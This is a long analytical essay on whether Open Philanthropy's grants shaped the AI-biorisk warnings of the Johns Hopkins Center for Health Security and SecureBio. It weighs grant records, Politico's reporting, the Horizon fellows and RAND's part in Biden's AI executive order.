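# The claim that Open Philanthropy funding drives AI-bioweapon warnings from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

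## What the critics said, and about whom

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaker that mostly gave away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funded work on pandemic prevention and AI safety, among other causes. In 2023 and 2024, as officials in Washington became interested in the idea that AI could help people make biological weapons, critics argued that Open Philanthropy's grants explained that interest. Most of this criticism appeared in Politico, in a series by Brendan Bordelon, who covered tech lobbying. His example from biosecurity was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS), a policy center that studies epidemics and biological weapons. The charge also extends to SecureBio, a nonprofit associated with the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, which works on early warning of pandemics and tests what AI models can do in biology.

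### The organizations and the terms

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). So it is fair to treat its grants in the disputed years as one couple's giving, advised by one staff. In *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025), the chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that the couple has given over $4 billion through the organization. He says the staff choose causes by their importance, how little other philanthropy they attract, and how much additional funding would help. He adds that when results are hard to measure, as with lowering the chance of catastrophe from bioterrorism, the staff rely more on qualitative comparison than on formal cost-effectiveness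 estimates. Much of the critics' objection is that this leaves a good deal to the judgment of a few people.

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces the movement to the utilitarian ethics of Peter Singer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity, early research on the long-term effects of AI, and a fashion for evidence-based giving among Silicon Valley's newly rich. These origins help explain why donors who pay for malaria prevention also pay for work on engineered pandemics and AI.

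CHS is much older than its connection with Open Philanthropy. D.A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, founded it in 1998. According to the center's *Our History*, it was the first nongovernment organization to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. It received its first very large Open Philanthropy grant at the start of 2017, when several federal agencies were also sponsoring it.

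AI biorisk, the subject of the disputed warnings, is the risk that AI helps someone cause a serious biological disaster, deliberately or accidentally. Two terms for the severity of such a disaster are often confused. CHS's *2017 Annual Report* defined global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) as events that could lead to disaster "beyond the collective capability" of governments and the private sector to control. The definition covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Existential risk is narrower, meaning human extinction or, in common usage, a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Congress wrote a similar distinction into law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's title on *Domestic Security* defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly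 harm or set back human civilization at the global scale."

A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would meet the wider definition but fall far short of the narrower one. A person can therefore worry about AI and engineered viruses without having any view about extinction or future generations. Some people in the field do reason from extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, argued that even a small chance of extinction from bioweapons can justify spending, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Andrew Snyder-Beattie later joined Open Philanthropy, and its grant page *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) lists him as the investigator for that year's grant to the center. This gives critics some reason to think that the funder was considering extinction when it paid CHS, but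 it doesn't show what CHS did with the money.

### The Politico series

Bordelon's first long article on the subject, "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington," appeared on 13 October 2023 and was mainly about people whose salaries Open Philanthropy was paying. They were more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, as Lazzaro (2023) summarized it for Fortune's readers in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Critics in the article feared that the arrangement would turn Congress toward the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would bind tech companies now, and many of them saw a conflict of interest in the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement was legal. Lazzaro pointed to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover such salaries.

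A week later, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported for Semafor that several well-funded AI think tanks had sprung up and that most had links to effective altruism. Her report supports Bordelon's account of a lot of new money in AI policy, but it is weaker evidence about biosecurity, which has its own institutions and a much longer history in Washington.

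In December 2023 Bordelon wrote about RAND, a think tank that had received Open Philanthropy money and played a part in President Biden's executive order on AI, and then about a congressional warning over a federal AI grant to RAND. "When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington" followed on 30 December and brought CHS into the coverage. In it, Bordelon wrote that "a small army of adherents to 'effective altruism'" had come to dominate how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. An anonymous biosecurity researcher in Washington called the funders linked to the movement "an epic infiltration." Nancy Connell, a biologist who had worked at CHS, alleged on the record that the funder's money had shifted the center's priorities.

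Neither the October article nor the 30 December article mentions SecureBio. The charge applies to SecureBio by extension, since it has also received Open Philanthropy money and also warns about AI and biology. It is therefore reasonable to ask the same questions about SecureBio, but the testimony Bordelon gathered about CHS cannot simply be applied to it. CHS had been working for almost two decades when the large grants began, so a former colleague could compare the center before and after. SecureBio is young and has no comparable earlier period.

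In January 2024, VentureBeat followed up on the series with *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, for which a reporter asked people outside the movement for their views. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said he did not think large language models posed an existential threat. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, saw "thoughtful attention to responsible use of AI" mixed with "less grounded fear-mongering." Both men run companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have a commercial stake in how much danger regulators see. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected the idea that officials were being duped and said many of them had worked on AI long before effective altruists arrived. His company, Gladstone AI, had taken no philanthropic money, but it sold AI education and testing to the government.

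### Money and motive

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, complained in Politico that the money in the debate was lopsided. The worry is that if one donor funds most of the people who study a danger and few donors fund skeptics, legislators will mostly hear from people who are worried, even if all of them are honest.

How lopsided the funding looks depends on which spending one includes. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, and Bordelon himself reported on 3 December 2023 that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to fund congressional staff who worked on AI. Companies that release their models openly also have a commercial reason to play down the danger of bioweapons, and they can pay to promote that view. Hanson's point is more plausible for biosecurity research, a small field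 where one large donor can provide most of the private money, than for AI policy as a whole.

Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had sat on OpenAI's board, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. The critics argue that if Congress required licenses for powerful AI models, the leading companies could afford the lawyers and testing but newcomers could not, which would benefit people close to the leading companies. They also argue that a frightening story about bioweapons would help such a law pass.

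Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that the rules would do the opposite. The Effective Altruism Forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* reproduces his reply. He wrote that rules aimed at frontier models, the most capable ones, would impose costs "specifically" on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so would favor start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems would be exempt. Bordelon countered that many AI experts disputed this, including Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House adviser, who said that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would give today's leading companies an advantage.

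Both men can be right about different laws. If a law sets a high threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper, Levine's account holds, and the rule never applies to a small company. Venkatasubramanian's account is better if the threshold stays fixed while ordinary models grow past it, or if a start-up is founded to build a frontier model. Neither argument is evidence about whether AI can help someone make a pathogen.

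The commercial motive is a poor explanation for the biosecurity grants in particular. Open Philanthropy made its first very large grant to CHS in early 2017, before Anthropic was founded in 2021. Berger dates the organization's support for AI safety to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. In a general defense of such giving in 2025, he argued that companies collect the rewards of advancing AI and biotechnology while other people bear the risks, so markets underinvest in safety and donors should fill the gap. This is nearly the opposite of the critics' account. Open Philanthropy has also said that most of its AI funding goes to training people and producing basic knowledge, with less for groups that advocate particular measures.

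Moskovitz and Tuna have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. This makes personal enrichment a less likely motive, but it does not remove the conflict of interest, since people can favor a company for reasons other than money. One participant in the forum thread, who thought Open Philanthropy had tried not to use the fellows for selfish ends, still called the point about investments, board seats and marriage "a very reasonable thing to say."

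### What the anonymous sources can show

Bordelon's anonymous biosecurity researchers said they feared losing funding if they spoke openly. If that fear was sincere, it suggests that Open Philanthropy had real power over careers in a small field, because researchers do not worry about offending a donor they can easily replace. The rest of what they said is hard to weigh. Because they were anonymous, readers cannot tell how many of them there were, whether they had applied for grants and failed, or whether they had ever worked with CHS. The phrase "an epic infiltration" described funders in policy circles, not the contents of anyone's research.

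Criticism from named sources carries more weight here, and some of it predates the dispute over AI. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, published *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* in 2019, four years before Bordelon's series. She wrote that heavy investment in one kind of risk "may irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking, scope of inquiry, and policy responses." She argued that global catastrophes are among the least likely biological events, that Open Philanthropy's money was absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity to study them, and that the funder had gained influence faster than scholars could examine the effects. She also disagreed about the threat itself, having argued in earlier articles that terrorists have neither the skill nor much wish to build weapons capable of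 causing such catastrophes, and that talk of bioterrorists draws attention away from states.

The person who posted Lentzos's article on the Effective Altruism Forum had also talked to biosecurity researchers, and came away more convinced that a single funder can steer a field. The poster reported that the researchers welcomed the new money but were uneasy about how suddenly it had changed which work was easiest to fund. Some established researchers had moved to work on global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), which they tended to regard as a valid concern that should not crowd out everything else. This account is secondhand and again anonymous, and the poster admitted piecing it together from several conversations. But the poster had no wish to embarrass the funder, which in one respect makes the account better evidence than the quotations in Politico.

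Other forum members disagreed. An adviser to philanthropists thought Lentzos had treated the field as zero-sum when Open Philanthropy could fund other biological work as well, and doubted that other funders apply no pressure. The adviser also found it odd to describe researchers as easily swayed by money while lamenting the loss of such intelligent people, and suggested that the funder's reasoning might have persuaded them to change focus. This last possibility is the hardest for the critics to answer, because a researcher who takes up a topic for the funding may produce the same publications as one who already wanted to work on it. Telling them apart takes evidence about what they were doing before the grant and what they would have done without it.

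The claim that Open Philanthropy's money drives the warnings therefore requires three things to be true, and Politico's sources address some more fully than others. First, the grants must have changed what CHS and SecureBio worked on, not just paid for more of what they already meant to do. Second, the money must have enabled their warnings to change laws, orders and agency plans. Third, the warnings must lack support from people outside the funder's circle. If government scientists or skeptical researchers test the danger for themselves and find it real, the grants may explain who raised the alarm first, but not why Washington was right or wrong to listen.

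## The grants, and whether they changed the center's agenda

Open Philanthropy published the amount and purpose of each grant, which provides a fairly good public record for testing whether its money changed what grantees worked on. It first funded CHS in October 2016, with a grant for a biosecurity fellowship. In February 2020 it made another grant for the center's degree students. The table lists its other grants to CHS and the main ones to SecureBio.

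| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHS | January 2017 | $16,000,000 over three years | General support, work on health security and preparedness, and an initiative on global catastrophic risks from pandemic pathogens |
| CHS | June 2018 | $127,600 | Fellowships and a panel at a synthetic biology conference |
| CHS | September 2019 | $20,192,755 over three years | Biosecurity, global catastrophic risks from pathogens, other work within the center's mission, and the biosecurity fellowship |
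| CHS | After February 2020 | $3,908,161 over three years | Doctoral program, including scholarships |
| CHS | March 2023 | $10,000,000 over three years | Biosecurity and reducing global catastrophic risks from pandemics |
| CHS | May 2023 | $381,220 | Early-career work on health security policy |
| CHS | 2024 | $86,981 | Early-career work on health security policy |
| SecureBio | November 2022 | $1,420,937 over three years | Research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology |
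| SecureBio | August 2023 | $340,000, later $570,000 | Early warning of pathogens |
| SecureBio | November 2024 | $4,000,000 over three years | General support |
| SecureBio | February 2025 | $3,430,000 | Sequencing and research for pandemic early warning |
| SecureBio | March 2025 | $37,000 | A study of how groups of experts score on a virology test built for AI models |

The CHS awards in the table total about $50.7 million, and none of their stated purposes mentions AI, not even that of the March 2023 grant, which Open Philanthropy made four months after ChatGPT's release. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017) comes closest, listing "assessing how new technologies could reduce or deepen those risks" as one aim of the grant. AI fits that aim, and a center with flexible funding can work on AI without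 a grant that names it. If Open Philanthropy paid for the center's early AI work, such as its November 2023 meeting on AI and biotechnology, it did so through such broad support.

Open Philanthropy was also cutting its core support at about the time CHS took up AI. Spread evenly over their terms, the three big grants were worth $5.3 million a year from 2017, about $6.7 million from 2019 and $3.3 million from 2023. The middle figure is approximate because Open Philanthropy revised the amount in July 2022. Halving the core grant makes it less likely that the funder was trying to buy AI warnings, although a center on a smaller grant may try harder to please. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of recent biosecurity grants showed nothing for CHS after a small award in 2024 to the center's program for early-career professionals.

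By contrast, Open Philanthropy had committed only about $1.8 million of its eventual $9.5 million to SecureBio when Bordelon's articles appeared in late 2023. The rest came later, including the general support described on Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* page of November 2024. Those later grants cannot have caused any warning that SecureBio gave in 2023, though they may have been a reward for one.

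Two of Open Philanthropy's grants to SecureBio name AI, and they total only $55,550. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* page of March 2025 describes the $37,000 study, which would compare AI models with experts working as a group instead of alone. The other $18,550 went to an online dashboard of how leading models perform on biology tests. The two grants earmarked for early warning total $4 million, about 72 times as much. General support could also have paid for AI testing, so $55,550 is a minimum. But most of the money Open Philanthropy gave for specific projects went to machines that read genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs.

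### What the 2017 grant paid for

Open Philanthropy explained the January 2017 grant at length because it was its largest yet in biosecurity, and CHS staff reviewed the explanation before publication. The grant was worth about $5.3 million a year, roughly equal to the center's entire previous annual budget. Open Philanthropy expected that budget to grow by only about half, to about $8 million, so its grant would cover about two-thirds of the total.

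About half of the grant replaced other funding. Roughly $1.3 million a year partly replaced unrestricted funds from UPMC, the Pittsburgh health system that CHS belonged to before it moved to Johns Hopkins. Another $1.5 million a year paid for staff time, so that people could stop taking on projects that CHS considered less important. The rest paid for new staff, including a communications director, and direct project costs.

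The $1.5 million is the clearest sign that Open Philanthropy meant to change what CHS staff worked on. CHS was to decide which projects to drop. But a project done partly for the income looks less important once another funder offers that money, and a researcher attached to the project could well have felt the change as pressure.

CHS planned to give about a third of its funding and staff time to global catastrophic risks, and two-thirds to general health security and preparedness. It expected its budget to grow from $5.3 million to $8 million, and a third of the new budget is almost exactly the amount of that growth. CHS could therefore have added the catastrophic-risk program without cutting spending on its ordinary work. Staff time is harder to expand, since new analysts do not replace senior people with twenty years in the field.

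The one-third figure is also imprecise. Open Philanthropy observed that many of the systems that would help prevent a catastrophe, such as disease surveillance and the distribution of drugs and vaccines, are also needed for smaller outbreaks. The same surveillance project could therefore be counted as work on either.

Open Philanthropy wrote that CHS did not seem to rank global catastrophic risks as highly as Open Philanthropy did, and might therefore choose different projects from the ones Open Philanthropy would ideally want. It was "not particularly concerned" because it planned to work with CHS to identify the priority projects. CHS had already sent a list of proposals and was open to continuing input.

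Open Philanthropy wrote, in a text that CHS staff had read, that it cared more about catastrophic risks than CHS did and expected to help choose the center's work. This is stronger evidence for the critics than anything their anonymous sources told Politico, although CHS kept control of a mostly unrestricted grant and many funders comment on project lists.

The center was not clearly freer before the grants. CHS had relied heavily on government grants and contracts, which in Open Philanthropy's view limited its independence, took up its leaders' time and made it harder to work on what it thought most important. Open Philanthropy argued that its money would let CHS make more candid policy recommendations. By this account, federal agencies had also been shaping the agenda, and a think tank that depends on federal contracts has reason to soften its criticism of federal policy. But the new funding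 was more concentrated, which weakens the argument. Several agencies with different missions had each paid for particular pieces of work, whereas one foundation would now supply two-thirds of the budget for a three-year term that it could decline to renew.

### The other funders

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS) never depended on Open Philanthropy alone. Its *Who We Are* lists Coefficient Giving among its funders, alongside the World Health Organization, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Food and Drug Administration, the Departments of Defense and State, the Gates, Rockefeller and Sloan foundations, and others. It gives no amounts, but PMLive reported that the CDC awarded CHS $23.5 million over five years in 2023 for a project on epidemic preparedness, as part of a network for outbreak analytics and disease modeling. That is $4.7 million a year, well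 above the $3.3 million a year from Open Philanthropy's 2023 core grant.

However, CHS has to spend the CDC's money on the project the CDC chose, while it can spend broad philanthropic support on subjects that nobody had thought of when the grant began, such as AI. Open Philanthropy's money therefore probably had more effect on new topics than its share of the budget would suggest.

Other donors have offered flexible money too. In November 2024, the biosecurity grantmaker Sentinel Bio advised an unnamed donor to give CHS $1,076,000 in general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*. Sentinel Bio also said it would work closely with the center on safeguarding advanced biotechnologies, so Open Philanthropy is not the only funder that expects some involvement in the center's work.

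SecureBio's income is more awkward because some of it comes from the companies whose models it tests. SecureBio says in its published principles that it asks some firms to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It accepts no funding that depends on the results, does not let developers remove unfavorable findings, and discloses in every public report whether the developer paid. OpenAI, for example, covered the cost of SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5.

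In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million, nearly twice the total of Open Philanthropy's grants to it. SecureBio may spend this money only on detecting pathogens, and says that the grant places no limits on what any part of the organization can publish. Its AI team has a separate budget and leadership. Governments also pay for its AI work. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological tests for the European Commission's AI Office over three years. It had earlier received an award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

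These payments create opposing incentives. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, which would make the evaluator's warnings milder. But SecureBio sells biological testing of AI models, and would sell less if everyone decided that AI biorisk was negligible. Neither incentive depends on Open Philanthropy.

### Connell's allegation and the center's reply

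Nancy Connell told Bordelon that her superiors at CHS had pressed researchers to work on catastrophic risks to secure grants. CHS replied that its work on such risks "long predated" the first Open Philanthropy grant and that the funder had not paid it to work on existential-level risks.

The first half of the reply is well supported. On 22 and 23 June 2001, CHS, then called the Center for Civilian Biodefense, and three other organizations ran an exercise called Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* describes how former senior officials played members of the National Security Council responding to a covert smallpox attack on Americans. Their three mock meetings covered 14 days of the epidemic, and real journalists asked the questions at staged press conferences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001),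 the script for the exercise, shows that the organizers worked hard to make it vivid, giving players briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips.

Lakoff writes in *Unprepared*, a history of how governments came to plan for epidemics, that a major task for biodefense advocates in those years was to convince officials that the threat of a biological attack was serious. The advocates built scenarios partly for this purpose, because no such attack had happened and nobody could say how likely one was. The center was thus warning Washington about rare, terrible events fifteen years before Open Philanthropy first funded it.

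Atlantic Storm followed in 2005, with former senior officials playing heads of state during another simulated smallpox attack. Open Philanthropy listed this exercise among the center's most valuable past work when it justified the 2017 grant. The list also included two papers from 2015. One, by Tom Inglesby, the center's director, and David Relman, dealt with pathogens of pandemic potential and the risk of bioterrorism. The other surveyed experts on how likely a bioterrorist attack was and found considerable disagreement, a result that does little to raise alarm.

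But in the same document, Open Philanthropy wrote that there had been "little to no recent work" on global catastrophic risks in biosecurity, and it gave filling that gap as one of its two reasons for the grant. The two big exercises were twelve and sixteen years old by then. CHS seems to have had a long-standing interest in mass-casualty attacks and some current research on dangerous pathogens, but no sustained program specifically on catastrophic risks until the grant paid for one.

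The vocabulary supports this reading. Scholars had been writing about "global catastrophic risks" since at least 2008, when Nick Bostrom co-edited a book with that title, and Open Philanthropy used the phrase for a whole division of its grantmaking. In 2017, the first year of the large grant, Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at CHS added the word "biological" and published the definition of "global catastrophic biological risks" that the field still uses. *For the Good of the Globe*, a later article on what states owe one another in such disasters, starts from that definition. Crystal Watson of CHS presented it in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2018), at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, and discussed how effective altruists might get involved.

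A new name can simply relabel old work. Dark Winter, for example, could be described as an exercise about a possible GCBR with no change to its script. But a name also affects which projects look central. A researcher studying hospital-acquired infections or laboratory safety in one country would have found the new heading a poor fit, and might reasonably have concluded that the center's leaders now wanted something else, which is close to what Connell alleged.

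The second half of the reply, about existential risk, describes the wording of the grants accurately. Every large grant refers to global catastrophic risks, and none refers to extinction. In practice, though, the center did not always distinguish catastrophic from existential risk. In 2017 and 2018 it studied how to communicate about global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs). The resulting report (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2019) has a part on communicating about "a catastrophic or existential risk," which uses nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change as cases. The report's short definition of a GCBR covers events that could harm the human species as a whole or "radically change the course of human civilization." This is much closer to existential risk than the 2017 definition, which depends on whether governments could control the disaster.

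CHS could fairly say that nobody had paid it to study extinction, but readers would have been wrong to conclude that it had avoided the subject. I would not call its work on the subject damning, since studying how to talk about the worst cases does not require believing they are likely.

### Selection or influence

A funder's grantees may share its worries because it chose people who already agreed with it, or because it influenced their work. The critics' claim that Open Philanthropy's money produced the warnings is true only if the funding influenced the center's work. If Open Philanthropy only chose grantees who already agreed with it, the critics would be left with only Hanson's complaint that funding is lopsided.

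There is evidence that Open Philanthropy chose a center that already shared its goals, and also that it influenced the center's agenda, though fairly mildly and openly. In 2017 each side publicly described their goals as a match, and Open Philanthropy considered CHS the leading American think tank in the field and admired its record. But Inglesby also predicted that the grant would have "a transformative impact on our work," the funder planned to help set priorities, and a third of the center's effort was to go to a subject that CHS had ranked lower than the funder did.

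Connell's account and the center's reply can both be true. Even without orders from Open Philanthropy, managers who knew that one donor paid for most of the budget, and knew what it cared about, had reason to encourage proposals it would like. The grant was also up for renewal within three years. A researcher could experience this as pressure to chase money while the director sincerely believed that the center was finally free to do its most important work. Deciding between those descriptions would require internal records showing, for example, which projects CHS turned down before and after 2017 and how staff divided their time. Connell's testimony is consistent with the published plan, but it is one person's account of what her superiors wanted.

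Comparing the center with similar organizations would help, but too few of them operate without Open Philanthropy's money. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was also giving $6.5 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and $450,000 to Brown University's Pandemic Center. When so many institutions in a small field share a funder, it is hard to tell what they would have worked on without it. This is a drawback of Open Philanthropy's success, and it makes Lentzos's 2019 warning about a field's "collective thinking" look more serious than the claim about one center.

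The grants also have a slower influence, through the people they support. Open Philanthropy gave $3.9 million for doctoral students at CHS, including scholarships for those planning careers in biosecurity, and paid for early-career jobs in health security policy. The fellowship had come first, and Open Philanthropy paid for another at the 2018 conference. This funding alters who the next generation of researchers will be, and perhaps which thesis topics they consider normal, without requiring established researchers to change topic.

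The evidence that funding influenced the center is weaker for its move from catastrophic biology to AI. Open Philanthropy pushed CHS toward catastrophic risks in 2017, when language models could barely hold a conversation, and its published purposes for the center never mentioned AI. By 2023, a group that spent a third of its time on engineered pandemics would have been negligent to ignore a technology that might help someone make one. Earlier funding may well explain why CHS had people ready to study that risk, but neither Connell's allegation nor the grant record shows that it also determined their conclusions.

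SecureBio's agenda is almost entirely explained by Open Philanthropy's choice of whom to fund, since it describes SecureBio as an organization that develops technologies and policy proposals against catastrophic pandemics. The money could still have shifted SecureBio's work between subjects, but the earmarked grants favored early warning. Open Philanthropy raised its first award for that work from $340,000 to $570,000, and Good Ventures' *SecureBio* page lists a later $3.4 million. The original 2022 grant, for reducing risks from advanced biotechnology, was broader and could have covered some work on AI. Bordelon did not accuse SecureBio, and its published rules on independence are about AI companies. Rules against control by developers do little about dependence on a donor, because an evaluator can turn down one company's test more easily than it can give up the grant that covers its operating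 expenses.

The funder has since become much more explicit about its concerns. In a call for biosecurity proposals with a deadline of May 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that advances in AI and biotechnology "may increase existential risk via multiple pathways," one of them being that AI could make novel biological weapons easier to pursue. Because applicants under that call know the funder's concerns before they write their proposals, it will be much harder to argue that a grantee whose work begins in 2026 or later came to AI biorisk without any prompting from the funder.

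## How the warnings reached policymakers

Open Philanthropy's money could explain official interest in AI biorisk only if its grantees also reached the people who write laws and orders. According to Bordelon, they did so through fellows working inside government and through RAND, which advised the White House on President Biden's executive order on AI. CHS invited officials to a meeting, testified before Congress and sent comments to agencies, all ordinary methods for a policy center.

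### Fellows in government

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy "effectively created" it in 2022, according to Bordelon's October 2023 article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and set aside nearly $3 million that year for the first group of fellows. By autumn 2023, the majority leader's three main deputies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI companies to be licensed, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for two congressional committees.

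Bordelon had good evidence for these placements, some of it from Horizon's own website, but much less about what the fellows did. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that they would help with "drafting legislation," and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Some fellows therefore probably worked on AI bills, but this evidence doesn't show that any of them added a provision about biological weapons to one.

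Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even at the start. However, according to a program document from August 2022, the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. Candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview, according to the same document, but inviting people with that interest still affects who applies.

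The congressional offices mostly replied that fellows worked under supervision and that members made their own decisions. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said its fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor and science law. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply.

Young's office said his fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was concentrating on Young's seat on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. But in January 2024 the commission published a paper on policy options for AI and biotechnology, and CHS was among the organizations that sent the commission comments. If a Horizon fellow did bring concern about AI biorisk into policy, it more plausibly happened through the commission than through the Senate's AI bills.

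An office could have a fellow and still act independently. The House Science Committee had one in October 2023, but two months later its Republican and Democratic leaders attacked the quality of AI safety research. Rounds told reporters in December that an AI-assisted "biological war" kept him up at night, but he opposed significant restrictions on American AI companies. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another printing of Bordelon's 30 December article, reports both remarks.

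### RAND and the executive order

RAND provides stronger evidence for the critics. In April 2023 it received $5.5 million, which Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) describes as support for technology policy training and a research fund. In May it received a gift for biosecurity, which Bordelon reported as $10 million and Open Philanthropy later listed as $14 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend all three gifts at his discretion.

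On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final.

That September, Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, told a Senate subcommittee that existing AI models could already help nonstate actors carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He cited no study for this. He made six recommendations:

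- Owners of very large computing clusters should report them to the government and check who uses them.
- Developers should protect frontier models from theft, perhaps starting with models trained using more than 10^26 operations.
- Independent assessors should examine those models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones could be held back from release.
- Companies and agencies should have a legally protected way to share safety problems.
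- Sellers of synthetic genes and the machines that make them should verify their customers.
- Providers should screen orders of genetic material above a certain length for dangerous sequences.

Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul."

Six weeks later Biden signed the order. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, overstated how closely the order followed Alstott's recommendations, telling Matheny that it captured all six. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) did adopt the 10^26 threshold, require reports on large computing clusters and set up screening of synthetic DNA. But developers had to report the results of their own safety tests, whereas Alstott wanted independent assessments that could delay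 a release. The screening rules applied only to buyers with federal funding.

Cruz's letter is also partisan. He treats the order as a plan for censorship and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies." His account of the drafting relies on Bordelon, who had reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on AI safety. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Even by RAND's account, a think tank that received large Open Philanthropy gifts helped shape a presidential order that dealt with AI and biological weapons.

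The effect of the money is harder to determine. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House, and Alstott had earlier managed biosecurity research for the intelligence agencies, so they did not need a foundation to introduce them to officials. Alstott's licensing plan was already circulating in the month of the first gift, so he had probably begun it before the money arrived. Open Philanthropy said it gave partly because Matheny's past work had impressed it. The gifts may have paid for staff and research that made RAND more useful to the White House, but I doubt they are the reason either man held his views. RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis, and that the gifts did not affect its recommendations.

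Hiring created another connection between Open Philanthropy and the White House. While working there, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to records the Washington Examiner obtained for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy had given the center $97 million, and supplied almost all its funding. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, which differed from Horizon's arrangement. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The article's main example is limits on chip exports, not biosecurity.

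The gifts also caused trouble for RAND. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI safety institute under the order. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, they complained that NIST planned to award research grants without open competition. They also cited a RAND report on AI and biological attacks as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. Two people who knew of the plans said RAND was a prospective grant recipient. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

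### When CHS began advising on AI

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS) entered the public debate on AI too late to explain Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The earliest item on the center's *AIxBio* (AI and biotechnology) page dates from 8 November. That item, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (Inglesby, 2023), is testimony to a Senate subcommittee on AI in health care, and it raised the danger of pandemics. The Pandora Report (2023) noted in October that CHS staff had recently advised the White House science office, but the advice concerned the oversight of risky pathogen research.

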